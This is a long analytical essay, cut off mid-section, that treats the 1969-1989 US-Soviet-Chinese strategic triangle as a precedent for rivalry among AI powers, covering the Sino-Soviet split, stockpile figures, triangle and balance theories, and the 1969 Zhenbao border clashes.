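# The Sino-Soviet-American strategic triangle as a precedent for rivalry among several AI powers

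## The three powers and their weapons before 1969

The Sino-Soviet-American strategic triangle was the rivalry from 1969 to 1989 among three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China. In a strategic triangle, each power takes its relations with the third into account when dealing with the second. The Soviet Union and China had been close allies a decade earlier, but in 1969 they fought on their common border. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and the Soviet Union and China did not restore normal relations until 1989.

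AI powers are states, alone or together with their companies, that can build and use the most capable AI systems. The triangle is a possible precedent for rivalry among several such powers because a threat or a bargain between any two rivals changes the position of the others. A two-sided history, such as the Soviet-American arms race, cannot show how that happens.

Most theory about nuclear threats comes from the Soviet-American contest. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Gerson (2010) considers that too narrow a base, since many nuclear rivalries are between a strong power and a weak, inexperienced one. In 1969 the Soviet Union had been a nuclear state for twenty years and China for five. Gerson adds that a single case provides evidence for testing general beliefs but cannot be used to predict what other governments will do.

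### The alliance and the split

On 14 February 1950, less than five months after the Chinese Communists founded their state, the Soviet and Chinese governments signed a thirty-year Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance. Each promised military help if Japan, or a state allied with Japan, attacked the other. The reference to an allied state was aimed at the United States, whose army was then occupying Japan. Gerson recounts that Moscow lent China $300 million at 1 per cent interest, sent thousands of military personnel, and handed over missile and aircraft technology. In an accord of 15 October 1957, it also promised a prototype atomic bomb and equipment for enriching uranium.

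Relations between China and the Soviet Union had been sour beneath the surface for some time. Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, thought that Joseph Stalin had treated him as a son rather than a brother. He also resented Stalin's unwillingness in 1950 to commit the Soviet air force to the Korean War, to which China sent an army. Relations got much worse under Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to his party in 1956. Mao, whose own authority rested on a similar style of rule, answered that Stalin had been 70 per cent correct. From then on Chinese writers accused the Soviet leaders of "revisionism", meaning the abandonment of Marxism, and Mao came to regard himself as the proper head of world communism.

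China and the Soviet Union fell out over control as well as doctrine. In 1958 the Chinese government asked for help building its own submarines. Moscow, which had already proposed a joint military radio station on Chinese soil, offered a jointly owned fleet instead. Mao later dated the break to that year, "because they wanted to control China militarily". Khrushchev had complaints too. He wanted calmer relations with Washington, but in August 1958 Mao, without first consulting Moscow, began shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, whom the United States protected.

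The quarrel over the bomb matters most for what came later because it already involved the United States. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet government told China that it would give no more nuclear help, because continuing would endanger its test-ban talks with the United States. Chinese leaders believed their ally had broken its word to reach an understanding with a common enemy, and they took the same view of the Limited Test Ban Treaty that Moscow and Washington signed in 1963.

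On 18 July 1960, without warning, the Soviet government announced that it was withdrawing all its personnel from China, saying that the Chinese no longer trusted the advisers. By the end of August every Soviet specialist, civilian and military, had left. Gerson blames Beijing more than Moscow for the wider split. The 1950 treaty stayed in force on paper.

### China and the United States

China was also on hostile terms with the United States, which did not recognise the People's Republic. Washington treated the defeated Nationalist government, which had fled to Taiwan in 1949, as the government of all China and supported its hold on China's seat at the United Nations. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. In September 1954 Chinese guns began shelling Nationalist-held islands, and that December, while the crisis continued, Washington signed a defence treaty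 with Taiwan, which Beijing regarded as a Chinese province. Renewed shelling in 1958 caused a second crisis. The two governments had no embassies in each other's capitals. From 1955 their diplomats met occasionally, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw, but achieved little.

Vietnam added a second dispute. American combat troops went into South Vietnam in 1965, and by early 1969 there were more than half a million of them. The United States was fighting North Vietnam, which China and the Soviet Union both armed. The two competed for North Vietnam's loyalty and by then were barely speaking to each other.

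By July 1964 Mao was telling his colleagues that they could not worry about "imperialism" (the Americans) and disregard "revisionism" (the Soviets), and that China had to prepare for war on two fronts. The Soviet Union and the United States were also hostile to each other, but they had embassies, summits and, after 1963, a treaty.

### Deterrence and compellence

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by threatening a response that would leave the opponent worse off for taking it. In September 1964 Khrushchev told Japanese visitors that if anyone forced war on the Soviet Union, it would fight with all its means and the aggressors "will die in it". *Compellence* means using threats to make an opponent do something. In October 1962 President Kennedy combined a naval blockade with the threat of attack to make Khrushchev remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. Compellence is usually harder because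 the opponent has to give way in public, while a government that yields to deterrence can say it never meant to act.

A *preventive strike* is an attack meant to destroy a rival's capability before it grows dangerous, as when Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A *second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and it protects a nuclear power from preventive strikes. Missile submarines are the clearest example, because any that an enemy cannot find can still retaliate after it has destroyed every base on land.

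These Western definitions did not quite match the Chinese ones. The traditional Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, means "to intimidate militarily", which Gerson considers closer to compellence. A Chinese leader could therefore think of a sharp first blow as defensive when a Soviet leader would see it as an attack, as happened in March 1969.

### The bomb and the stockpiles

China built its bomb without the Soviet prototype. The encyclopedia entry *China and weapons of mass destruction*, on iiab.live, dates the first atomic test to 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev fell from power, and the first hydrogen bomb test to 17 June 1967. China took thirty-two months to get from the first test to the second, compared with more than seven years for the United States.

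A successful test is a long way from a usable force, as the stockpile figures for 1969 show. The American figure is the official count for the end of the fiscal year, from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet and Chinese figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, specialists in counting warheads, whose yearly series appears in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

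| Power | Nuclear warheads, 1969 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27,552 | Official count, Department of Energy |
| Soviet Union | about 10,500 | Norris and Kristensen's estimate, CNDP India |
| China | about 50 | Norris and Kristensen's estimate, CNDP India |

How far can one trust the two estimates? For the United States, Norris and Kristensen arrived at 27,342, within 1 per cent of the official count. There is no such check on their Soviet and Chinese figures, and the Chinese one is the shakier: in 2006 they halved their estimate of China's arsenal at that time, from 400 warheads to 200, because of new information. Secrecy is still the difficulty. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that they keep up to date, warn that most nuclear states disclose almost nothing about their stockpiles. But even if the true Chinese number for 1969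 was 25 or 100, the Soviet Union had at least a hundred warheads for each Chinese one. (For the start of 2026 the same tally puts the military stockpiles at about 3,700 American, 4,400 Russian and 620 Chinese warheads, a far smaller gap.)

Warhead totals also understate the Soviet Union's strength relative to the United States. The Soviet stockpile had doubled since 1964, while the American one had been shrinking since 1967. By 1969 the two countries had roughly equal numbers of delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry the warheads.

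China's leaders did not believe their small arsenal was enough to deter a Soviet attack, so they relied on manpower and the prospect of a long war that no invader could finish. Mao had taught since the 1930s that people, not weapons, decide wars, and in 1966 the army's newspaper called courage and sacrifice a "moral atom bomb". Some of this was propaganda, but Gerson treats it as the core of China's actual strategy against the Soviet Union.

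### The river border

Russia and China fixed the eastern part of their border along the Amur and Ussuri rivers in the 1860 Treaty of Peking. Chinese governments called the treaty "unequal", forced by a strong Russia on a weak China, and said it had taken 400,000 square kilometres from them. The practical dispute was much smaller and concerned the hundreds of islands in the rivers. China put the boundary at the *thalweg*, the centre line of the main channel, which it described as the normal rule for navigable rivers. The Soviet government put it along the Chinese bank, which gave it every island, and relied on a map that the two empires had exchanged in 1861. Chinese officials replied that the map's scale, smaller than 1:1,000,000, was too small to show where in a river the boundary ran.

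Neither country needed the islands. Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), which later became famous, is uninhabited and often under water, and was used for logging and drying fishing nets. The Chinese government did not raise the subject while the alliance was healthy. It did so in March 1963, after Khrushchev had remarked on China's patience with the colonies of Hong Kong and Macao. The *People's Daily* asked whether he wanted to reopen all the unequal treaties.

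Border talks opened in Beijing in February 1964 and came close to success. The Chinese side wanted Moscow to admit that the old treaty was unequal before the two signed a new one. The Soviet side refused, because the admission would weaken its legal claim if no new treaty followed. But its negotiators accepted the thalweg, the line of the river's deepest channel, as the border. This would have given China some 400 islands, including Zhenbao, and the two delegations drafted a treaty for the eastern border. Moscow would not sign until the two sides settled other points, above all the islands near Khabarovsk. Then on 10 July Mao told visiting Japanese socialists that Russia had taken the land east of Lake Baikal about a century before, and that China had "not yet presented our account". The Soviet government recalled its delegation.

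Mao later said that he had been firing "blank shots" to make Khrushchev nervous and get a better treaty. If so, it was a failed attempt at compellence. Gerson doubts the story because Mao often presented his blunders as strategy after the fact. Whatever his motive, Mao's brief remarks to foreign guests ended the best chance of a settlement before the shooting began.

### The Soviet build-up

Relations with China did not improve after Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in October 1964, and from 1965 the Soviet Union reinforced the border. It had 14 divisions there that year, only two of them ready for combat. By 1969 it had between 27 and 34 (American intelligence reports disagree), about half of them ready, with 270,000 to 290,000 men. A defence treaty signed in January 1966 let it station troops in Mongolia, a Soviet ally between the two countries. From 1967 it also deployed the Scaleboard,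 a mobile missile with a 500-kiloton nuclear warhead and a range of 500 miles, enough to reach Beijing from Mongolia.

China had more divisions in the region, about 59, but they were lightly armed and travelled mostly on foot. According to the US Pacific Command's history for 1969, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), Soviet conventional forces near the border had doubled in three years with no parallel Chinese build-up. American officers thought the Soviets might be guarding against Chinese adventurism or preparing for a possible strike on China's nuclear and missile plants. The same divisions could have served either purpose, so Chinese planners had good reason to assume the worse one.

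Meanwhile Soviet and Chinese patrols kept meeting on the islands. China said the Soviets had provoked 4,189 incidents between October 1964 and March 1969, a figure the historian Niu Jun considers inflated. A later Russian account gives a figure of 8,690 incidents on the Chinese side between 1965 and 1968. Most incidents involved shouting, fists, clubs or fire hoses. On 5 January 1968, however, a fight on Qiliqin Island killed four Chinese, the first deaths in these clashes. China's Central Military Commission ordered commanders to prepare a limited counter-attack, but Soviet patrols then became less frequent and the opportunity to carry it out passed.

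That August, Soviet and allied armies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its communist government's reforms, and Moscow claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries (the "Brezhnev Doctrine"). Because China was also socialist, its leaders feared that they might be next. When fighting with Soviet patrols resumed around Zhenbao that winter, they returned to the idea of a counter-attack.

### Main events, 1969–1991

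- **March 1969:** Chinese and Soviet troops fight on Zhenbao Island.
- **September 1969:** Premiers Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai meet at Beijing airport.
- **October 1969:** China puts its nuclear forces on alert; border talks open in Beijing.
- **November 1969:** Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic arms (SALT) begin.
- **July 1971:** Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, visits Beijing in secret.
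- **October 1971:** The People's Republic takes over China's seat at the United Nations.
- **February 1972:** Nixon visits China.
- **May 1972:** Nixon and Brezhnev sign the first SALT agreements in Moscow.
- **June 1973:** The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War.
- **September 1976:** Mao dies.
- **November 1978:** The Soviet Union and Vietnam sign a friendship treaty.
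- **December 1978:** Vietnam invades Cambodia, whose government China supports.
- **January 1979:** The United States and China open diplomatic relations.
- **February–March 1979:** China invades northern Vietnam and withdraws.
- **June 1979:** President Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II, which the United States never ratifies.
- **December 1979:** Soviet troops invade Afghanistan.
- **March 1982:** Brezhnev, speaking in Tashkent, offers China better relations.
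- **August 1982:** Washington and Beijing issue a communiqué on American arms sales to Taiwan.
- **July 1986:** Mikhail Gorbachev, speaking in Vladivostok, offers China concessions.
- **December 1987:** Gorbachev and President Reagan sign the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.
- **February 1989:** The last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan.
- **May 1989:** Gorbachev visits Beijing, and China and the Soviet Union restore ordinary relations.
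- **May 1991:** The two governments sign an agreement on the eastern border.
- **December 1991:** The Soviet Union dissolves.

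## Working out which position each power holds

By early 1969 each of the three governments had two rivals. Each needed to know whether its two quarrels were separate, or whether a concession to one rival would change what the other did. If the quarrels were connected, it also mattered which government was in the best position. Political scientists have proposed several ways to work this out, which are simple enough to do on paper but do not always give the same answer.

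### When three powers form a triangle

The standard account comes from Lowell Dittmer, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Strategic Triangle*, Dittmer (1981) set two preconditions for a strategic triangle. Each government must recognise that all three matter strategically, and the relationship between any two must depend on how each stands with the third. In *Japan, China and the American Pivot*, Dittmer (2014) added that alliances and dogma must leave the governments free to manoeuvre, and that each must carry enough weight for its defection to upset the strategic balance.

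China did not have that freedom in 1950. It had just signed the alliance with Moscow, and it accepted Soviet leadership of world communism and copied the Soviet model of development. An early sign of a triangle came in June 1959, when Moscow put its test-ban talks with Washington ahead of nuclear help to China. By 1969 neither the alliance nor the common ideology restrained China or the Soviet Union.

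Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, leaves Cold War China off the list of great powers because its conventional forces were backward and it had no assured second-strike capability. A Cold War memorandum from the Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College described a "tripolar" balance, one with three great powers, as only a possibility by the end of the century. China's nuclear stockpile was so small in 1969 that these assessments are hard to dispute.

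A state can belong to a strategic triangle without being a great power, or "pole", which must be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out war against the strongest state. A member of a triangle only has to make a difference by changing sides, and Motin accepts that triangles can form under any distribution of power. China made a difference mainly through its army and location, because the Soviet divisions near its border could not also face Western Europe. *The collapsing triangle*, a study of American and Soviet policy from 1969 to 1980, gives China a crucial role in both superpowers' calculations from the late 1960s. The 1970s therefore had a triangle but only two poles, so theories about three poles do not automatically apply.

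In May 1983 RAND, an American research organisation, held a two-day workshop on the strategic triangle. *Managing the Strategic Triangle* (Levin and Pollack, 1984) reports considerable disagreement among the specialists there about whether the idea was useful to policy planners. Most wanted Washington to deal with the Soviet Union and China on a mainly bilateral basis, and thought that too much manipulation could easily backfire. But they recognised that American policy towards either one affected the other, intentionally or not, which is the same as Dittmer's precondition.

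### The patterns and what each position is worth

Dittmer's 1981 article describes three patterns. In a *ménage à trois*, all three powers are on good terms. In a *stable marriage*, two are on good terms with each other and hostile to the third. In a *romantic triangle*, one power, the pivot, is on good terms with the other two, who are hostile to each other and compete for its favour. His later paper adds the *unit veto*, in which all three are hostile to each other. These four are the only possible patterns if every relationship is either friendly or hostile.

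Dittmer ranks the pivot highest, then a partner in a marriage, then a member of a ménage, and the outcast last. A ménage comes below a marriage because a power's satisfaction depends partly on the others' dissatisfaction. The pivot can extract concessions from both rivals because each fears that the other will get a better deal.

*The Impact of Trump Politics on US-China-Taiwan Relations* (Narii, 2017) describes how the political scientist Pao Tsung-ho scored these positions. A power scores +1 for each of its friendly relationships and −1 for each hostile one. It also scores +1 if the other two powers are hostile to each other, since they cannot then combine against it, and −1 if they are friendly.

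| Position | Its own two relationships | The other two powers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | +1, +1 | hostile: +1 | +3 |
| Member of a ménage | +1, +1 | friendly: −1 | +1 |
| Partner in a marriage | +1, −1 | hostile: +1 | +1 |
| Rival courting the pivot | +1, −1 | friendly: −1 | −1 |
| One of three enemies | −1, −1 | hostile: +1 | −1 |
| Outcast | −1, −1 | friendly: −1 | −3 |

The table also shows why patterns change. Among three enemies, any two gain 2 points each by making peace, so a marriage should form. The outcast can then gain 2 points by winning over one of the partners, who also gains 2 by becoming the pivot, while the other partner loses 2. Finally, the two rivals can each gain 2 by settling their quarrel, which lowers the pivot's score.

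Pao treats the ménage as the point where the triangle settles, because none of the three powers wants to spoil its own friendships. Dittmer thinks it is typically unstable and short-lived. Both views are compatible with the numbers, because no member of a ménage gains by starting a quarrel itself, but each would gain 2 points if the other two fell out. How long the ménage lasts depends on whether anyone can cause a quarrel between the other two.

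However, the scores don't predict when relations will change. In 1972 the Soviet Union and China could each have gained by reconciling, but they took seventeen years to do it. Ideology did much to keep them apart, and Dittmer's 1981 model deliberately leaves out domestic politics. *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis*, a 2017 Asan Forum essay, attributes fifty years of failure to predict the triangle's course to an emphasis on national interests at the expense of national identities.

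Dittmer's explanation of change is looser than Pao's. Governments try to preserve a pattern they like through a treaty or a common ideology, and crises then test the commitment. Moscow and Beijing used both in 1950, but their alliance failed that test over Taiwan and nuclear weapons. The 2014 paper adds unequal growth as a second cause. A power that grows faster than the others becomes a more attractive partner and a more dangerous enemy, so the others compete to align with it. The strongest power is therefore the natural pivot if it can deal with both rivals. In 1972 that was the United States, which was also the least threatened of the three.

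Relations with a strong power are worth more than relations with a weak one, and a variant of the scoring by Brantly Womack and others, which Narii also sets out, allows for this. It multiplies each relationship by the other party's strength, and the relationship between the other two by their average strength. Give the United States a strength of 9, the Soviet Union 6 and China 3 (the figures are only for illustration), and suppose that China begins as the outcast. Its score is −9 − 6 − 7.5, or −22.5. If the United States then befriends China while keeping its good relations with Moscow, the scores change as follows:

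| Power | China as outcast | United States as pivot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +7.5 | +13.5 | +6 |
| Soviet Union | +12 | 0 | −12 |
| China | −22.5 | −4.5 | +18 |

On these numbers the weakest power gains three times as much as the pivot does, and the Soviet Union has good reason to object.

All this arithmetic depends on classing each relationship as friendly or hostile, and Narii points out that neither Dittmer nor the researchers who followed him state a test for doing so. In practice they look at such things as new leaders, important agreements and the volume of exchanges. The Soviet-American relationship in 1969 is hard to class. The two countries aimed thousands of warheads at each other, but they also had embassies, a test-ban treaty and, from that November, arms talks. If the relationship was hostile, China was one of three enemies and scores −1 in Pao's table,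 but if it was friendly, China was the outcast and scores −3. Chinese leaders had reason to fear they were the outcast, because they had taken the test-ban treaty for collusion against them.

One can avoid this problem by defining the pivot as the power that has better relations with each of the other two than they have with each other. But this definition depends only on how the three relationships rank, and the best two always have one power in common, so some power always qualifies. In late 1950 it was the Soviet Union, which was allied with China and had an embassy in Washington while American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other in Korea. It was hardly a pivot in Dittmer's sense, because the Americans were not bidding for its favour. A useful test must also include what each of the other two would lose if the supposed pivot turned away.

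### Multiplying the signs

Structural balance theory began in psychology in the 1940s, when Fritz Heider studied how a person's liking for someone else fits with what both of them think of a third thing. Each of the three relationships is either positive or negative. If the product of their signs is positive, the triad is "balanced" and should last, as when two friends share an enemy. If the product is negative, as when someone's two friends hate each other, there is tension, and one of the signs should change. Doreian and Mrvar, in *Structural Balance and Signed International Relations*, describe how Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary extended the idea to larger groups in 1956. Cartwright and Harary proved that if every member has a relationship with every other and all the triads are balanced, the group splits into two camps, friendly inside and hostile to each other.

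For the three powers the rule works out like this:

| Year | US–Soviet | US–China | Sino-Soviet | Product | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | − | − | + | + | No change | The alliance held for most of a decade |
| 1969 | − | − | − | − | Change | The United States and China made contact by 1971 |
| 1972 | + | + | − | − | Change | The pattern lasted until about 1979 |
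| 1989 | + | + | + | + | No change | The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 |

The 1950 forecast was sound. The 1969 forecast is weaker than it looks, because all three relationships had been negative since the early 1960s, so the supposedly unstable pattern had already lasted for years. In 1967 James Davis redefined the all-negative triad as balanced, in effect allowing for more than two hostile camps. His version accounts for those years of stalemate but gives no reason to expect the change that came in 1971.

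The 1972 pattern clearly doesn't fit Heider's rule. Two positive signs and one negative give a negative product, so the pattern should have been under strain from the start, yet it lasted about seven years. When détente collapsed, the Soviet-American sign turned negative and the product became positive, as the rule predicts. But a prediction that takes seven years to come true is of little help to a government deciding what to do next month.

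Heider reasoned from the discomfort people feel when their friends are enemies. A pivot has no such discomfort, because its advantage comes from the quarrel between its friends. Neither rival could improve its position by breaking with the pivot. If Moscow had broken with Washington in 1972, it would have faced the United States and China together, and its score in Pao's table would have fallen from −1 to −3. The two rivals could gain only by reconciling, which required some trust between governments that had large armies on a disputed border.

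Another possible answer is that the Soviet-American plus sign of 1972 was wrong. The two countries had signed agreements but remained military rivals all over the world. Changing that sign to a minus makes the product positive, as the theory requires. But an analyst who picks the sign after seeing the outcome can make the rule fit almost any history. *Balance correlations, agentic zeros, and networks* (2023) argues for counting neutral relations as well as friendly and hostile ones. A neutral relation, scored as zero, would suit the Soviet-American relationship of 1969, but it makes the whole product zero, so the simple rule gives no forecast.

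Doreian and Mrvar followed relations among states from 1946 to 1999, as the number of states grew from 64 to 155. They measured imbalance by counting unbalanced triads and by finding the smallest number of relationships that would have to change to balance the whole network. Both measures provide further evidence against the idea that states drift towards balance. States may fail to do so partly because each belongs to many triads at once, and a change that balances one triad can unbalance others. For the Cold War triangle alone, however, *A structural approach to alignment* found a tendency towards balance from 1971 to 1988.

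### Coalitions and the weakest power

In 1956 the American sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of three-sided contests based on the parties' relative strength. *Interactive model of the China-US-Russia triangle relationship* summarises the theory as saying that two parties often join against the third, typically the weaker against the stronger. The result depends on how strength is distributed, and Caplow distinguished six distributions.

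If three powers have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest cannot dominate alone, because any two together outweigh the third. If each would also rather lead a coalition than follow, the power with 3 does not want to join the power with 4, which would lead, so it turns to the power with 2. The strongest would lead either partner, but only the weakest is willing to join it. The weakest therefore receives two offers, and its choice decides which of the other two is on the winning side.

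That looks like China's position around 1970, but the comparison depends on the powers' relative strengths. If their strengths are 9, 3 and 2, the strongest outweighs the other two combined and does not need to court either. The 1969 triangle fit this pattern when measured in warheads, because the Soviet and Chinese stockpiles together were less than half the size of the American one. China's importance shows up only when armies and geography are counted, and there is no agreed unit for measuring those.

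Motin, drawing on the American political scientist Randall Schweller, uses strengths of 9, 6 and 3 to argue that the two weaker powers should combine against the strongest. In this example, two allies divide the strength of the power they defeat, with two-thirds going to the stronger ally. If the weakest power helps the strongest destroy the middle power, the strongest ends up with 13 and the weakest with 5. If it helps the middle power destroy the strongest, the middle power ends up with 12 and the weakest with 6. The weakest power faces a stronger neighbour either way, but the gap is smaller in the second case.

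China did the reverse, moving towards the United States, the strongest of the three by most measures, and against the Soviet Union. Dittmer's view that the others compete to align with the strongest power fits this better than Motin's rule does. But distance may be a simpler explanation, since the Soviet army was on China's border and the United States was across an ocean. Motin calls geography the strongest counter-argument to the rule when applying it to Russia's present partnership with China. China wanted protection from an attack, not to destroy anyone and divide the spoils, and an example in which every alliance ends in conquest leaves out that motive.

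### Are three-power systems especially unstable?

Many theorists think three is the worst number of great powers. The balance-of-power theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that three would soon become two, because two of them would gang up on the third and share the spoils. Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) treats the Second World War as a product of such a system, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as its poles. Drawing on Schweller's reasoning, Motin argues that any cooperation between two equal poles threatens the existence of the third, which has no other possible ally. With four or five great powers, an isolated state can look for another ally, and with only two, neither faces a combination of the others. But Motin rejects the wartime example, because France ranks among the leading military powers in Schweller's own figures for 1940.

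Other scholars reach the opposite conclusion. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that three roughly equal powers should stay at peace. If one attacks another and wins, the third will face an opponent twice its size, so it must rescue the victim. The attacker can foresee this and so does not attack. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose added in 1989 that three powers are more stable than two, because with only two, nobody is left to save the one that weakens. These scholars and Waltz differ over what the third power does when a war starts. Wagner's argument requires it to rescue the victim promptly and without fail, while Waltz expects it to take a share of the spoils.

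Motin tried to settle the matter with history. Modern history offers no clear case of three great powers, so the comparison uses three ancient systems:

- **The eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC:** Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon.
- **China, AD 214–264:** Wei, Wu and Shu, the "Three Kingdoms".
- **China, 535–577:** two northern states and one southern state, all of which changed dynasty or name along the way.

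Motin picked cases that differed in technology, geography and culture, so that any common pattern could be attributed to the number of powers. In each case, Motin counts "central wars", large wars that involved most of the great powers and could have destroyed at least one of them. There were nine in 174 years, or one every 19 years. In Motin's earlier work, the interval was 35 years for systems of two powers and 39 for systems of more than three. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. Four times, one power seemed about to collapse, and the other two rushed to seize its territory.

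This evidence is weaker than it looks. Motin admits that one could treat the whole Three Kingdoms period as a single war, and merging its three wars into one would lengthen the average interval from 19 years to 25. The baseline for systems of more than three powers also varies, from one central war every 39 years in the earlier data to one every 85 years in a larger dataset of Motin's. More seriously, the rivals in every case were fighting over the remains of a fallen or divided empire and wanted to reunite it under their own rule. States with that aim might fight just as often in a system of two or five powers.

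None of the ancient powers had nuclear weapons either. The rulers of Wei could destroy Shu without any risk that Shu would destroy their capital in return. A government that attacks a nuclear power has to consider that risk, and rushing to divide up a collapsing rival is far more dangerous if the rival still controls its missiles. The three powers fought no central war from 1969 to 1989, but that does not settle the question. Even if such wars broke out at random at Motin's rate of one every 19 years, there would be about one chance in three of getting through twenty years without one.

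*Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (Garg, June 2026) treats escalation as a game of subtraction. Each theatre of a crisis, such as Europe or the Pacific, is some number of steps from nuclear use. Two sides take turns, and each turn a side must move one theatre closer to nuclear use by at least one step and at most a fixed maximum for that theatre. The winner depends on the remainders left after dividing each theatre's distance by one more than its maximum. These remainders are combined with "exclusive or", an operation on binary digits that gives zero for two equal numbers. If the result is zero, the side whose turn it is loses against perfect play.

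Suppose Europe is seven steps away, with a maximum of two steps per move, and the Pacific is six steps away, with a maximum of three. The remainders are 1 and 2, which combine to 3, so the side to move can win. It moves Europe two steps closer, which makes both remainders 2, so they combine to zero on its opponent's turn.

Garg points out that no such formula exists for three players, because the outcome depends on who forms coalitions and on how players choose between moves that are equally good for them. Garg takes this as formal support for the view that three-power rivalry is harder to analyse and "plausibly less stable".

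The first half of that is right, but the second does not follow. A system can last without a formula that predicts the winner. Physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity, yet the Sun, the Earth and the Moon have stayed together for billions of years. Players in Garg's game must also escalate at every turn and can never de-escalate, so every game, stable or not, ends in nuclear use, whether two play or three. The theorem only predicts which side runs out of moves, and it assumes that taking the last step wins. When Garg reverses this, so that the last step loses, the formula fails even for two players.

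To show that a third player makes escalation more dangerous, one would have to let players stay at their current level of escalation or de-escalate, and compare how often the two-player and three-player games end in nuclear use. Garg leaves de-escalation to future work.

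## Sending threats while a third power listens: the 1969 border crisis

Real governments can stall or offer talks as well as escalate, and in 1969 the Soviet and Chinese governments did all three. The United States overheard many of the threats and published one of them, and Chinese leaders studied its actions and inaction for signs of whose side it was on.

### The ambush of 2 March

China's opening signal took weeks to prepare. On 19 February the General Staff and the Foreign Ministry approved a plan for an attack at Zhenbao, and Mao authorised it. The island suited China because Soviet negotiators had been ready to give it up in 1964 and because it was about 100 metres from the Chinese bank and 400 from the Soviet one. According to Gerson, the troops had orders to strike suddenly, avoid a long fight and bring back proof, such as photographs or captured weapons.

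During the night of 1 March about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto the island, dug foxholes and ran a telephone wire back to the bank. Around eleven the next morning, 20 to 30 Chinese border guards marched across the ice in full view, shouting Maoist slogans. Soviet guards came out to order them off, as they had often done before. The front row of Chinese scattered, the row behind opened fire, and the men in the foxholes joined in. The Soviets needed nearly two hours and reinforcements from another post to drive them back.

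Most historians think that Mao meant the attack to deter the Soviet Union. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia and four years of Soviet reinforcement on the border, he wanted to show that China would fight. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the regional commander that this was a local border war and that China did not want to expand it.

Some have argued that Mao wanted a foreign crisis to unite China during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against supposed enemies within the party that had brought violence and chaos since 1966. The political scientist Taylor Fravel objects that the turmoil had been worse in earlier years, when a foreign crisis would have been more useful. Others have argued that Mao wanted to draw Washington's attention to the quarrel, but China had cancelled a meeting with American diplomats in February and made no overture to the United States that spring.

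Gerson finds no sign that Soviet or Chinese nuclear weapons influenced China's decision to attack, though Soviet leaders may have assumed that they did. Those leaders were shocked that China had attacked when it was so badly outgunned, and this left them unable to tell what it might do next. In June, Brezhnev reminded a conference of communist parties how lightly Mao had once spoken of half of mankind dying in a nuclear war.

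### The Soviet reply of 15 March

Each government blamed the other for the second clash, but most scholars think the Soviets started it, to teach China a lesson in return. The battle lasted nine hours and involved some 2,000 Chinese troops. The Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, fired about 10,000 artillery rounds and flew 36 sorties. They also used the Grad, a truck-mounted launcher with 40 rocket tubes, for the first time. Accounts differ on whether Brezhnev or a commander on the spot approved its use. Soviet nuclear missile forces in the Far East then stayed on alert until 20 March.

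This time the message got through. Mao reportedly told the army to stop fighting. He also told colleagues that day to prepare China's nuclear bases for a bombing attack, according to Chinese documents translated in Chen and Wilson's *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*.

By chance, the United States had sent its own signal a few hours earlier. On 14 March Nixon announced a missile defence system designed to counter a Soviet attack and the kind of attack China might be able to make within ten years. Mao concluded, "We are now isolated. No one wants to make friends with us."

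The number of dead and wounded is still disputed. The table gives the Soviet government's figure for 2 March and a higher one from *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American documents. It also gives two estimates for 15 March by the political scientist Thomas Robinson and a total by Lorenz Lüthi, a historian of the Sino-Soviet split.

| Clash | Soviet losses | Chinese losses | Source |
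|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 31 dead, 14 wounded | Unknown | Soviet government |
| 2 March | About 50 dead | Not given | Burr |
| 15 March | 60 casualties | 800 casualties | Robinson, 1981 |
| 15 March | 140 casualties | 39 casualties | Robinson, 2003 |
| Both March clashes | Over 200 casualties, at least 91 of them dead | 91 casualties, 30 of them dead | Lüthi |
| 13 August | Not given | 38 dead | Gerson |

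Robinson's two estimates differ even on which side lost more men on 15 March. Lüthi's total supports the later estimate. If that estimate is right, the Soviets lost more men than the Chinese in their show of superior firepower, and they still failed to clear the island.

### Threats that Beijing ignored

The Soviet nuclear hints began on 8 March, when the army's newspaper reminded "any provocateurs" of the missiles in the Far East. On 15 March a Moscow radio station told listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had no rockets able to carry nuclear warheads. Two days later the station spoke of China letting people die undefended. Soviet leaders never made such threats in person, and American analysts classed the station as unofficial. When Western newspapers reported that Moscow had threatened a nuclear strike, Moscow called the story a "provocative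 false rumor".

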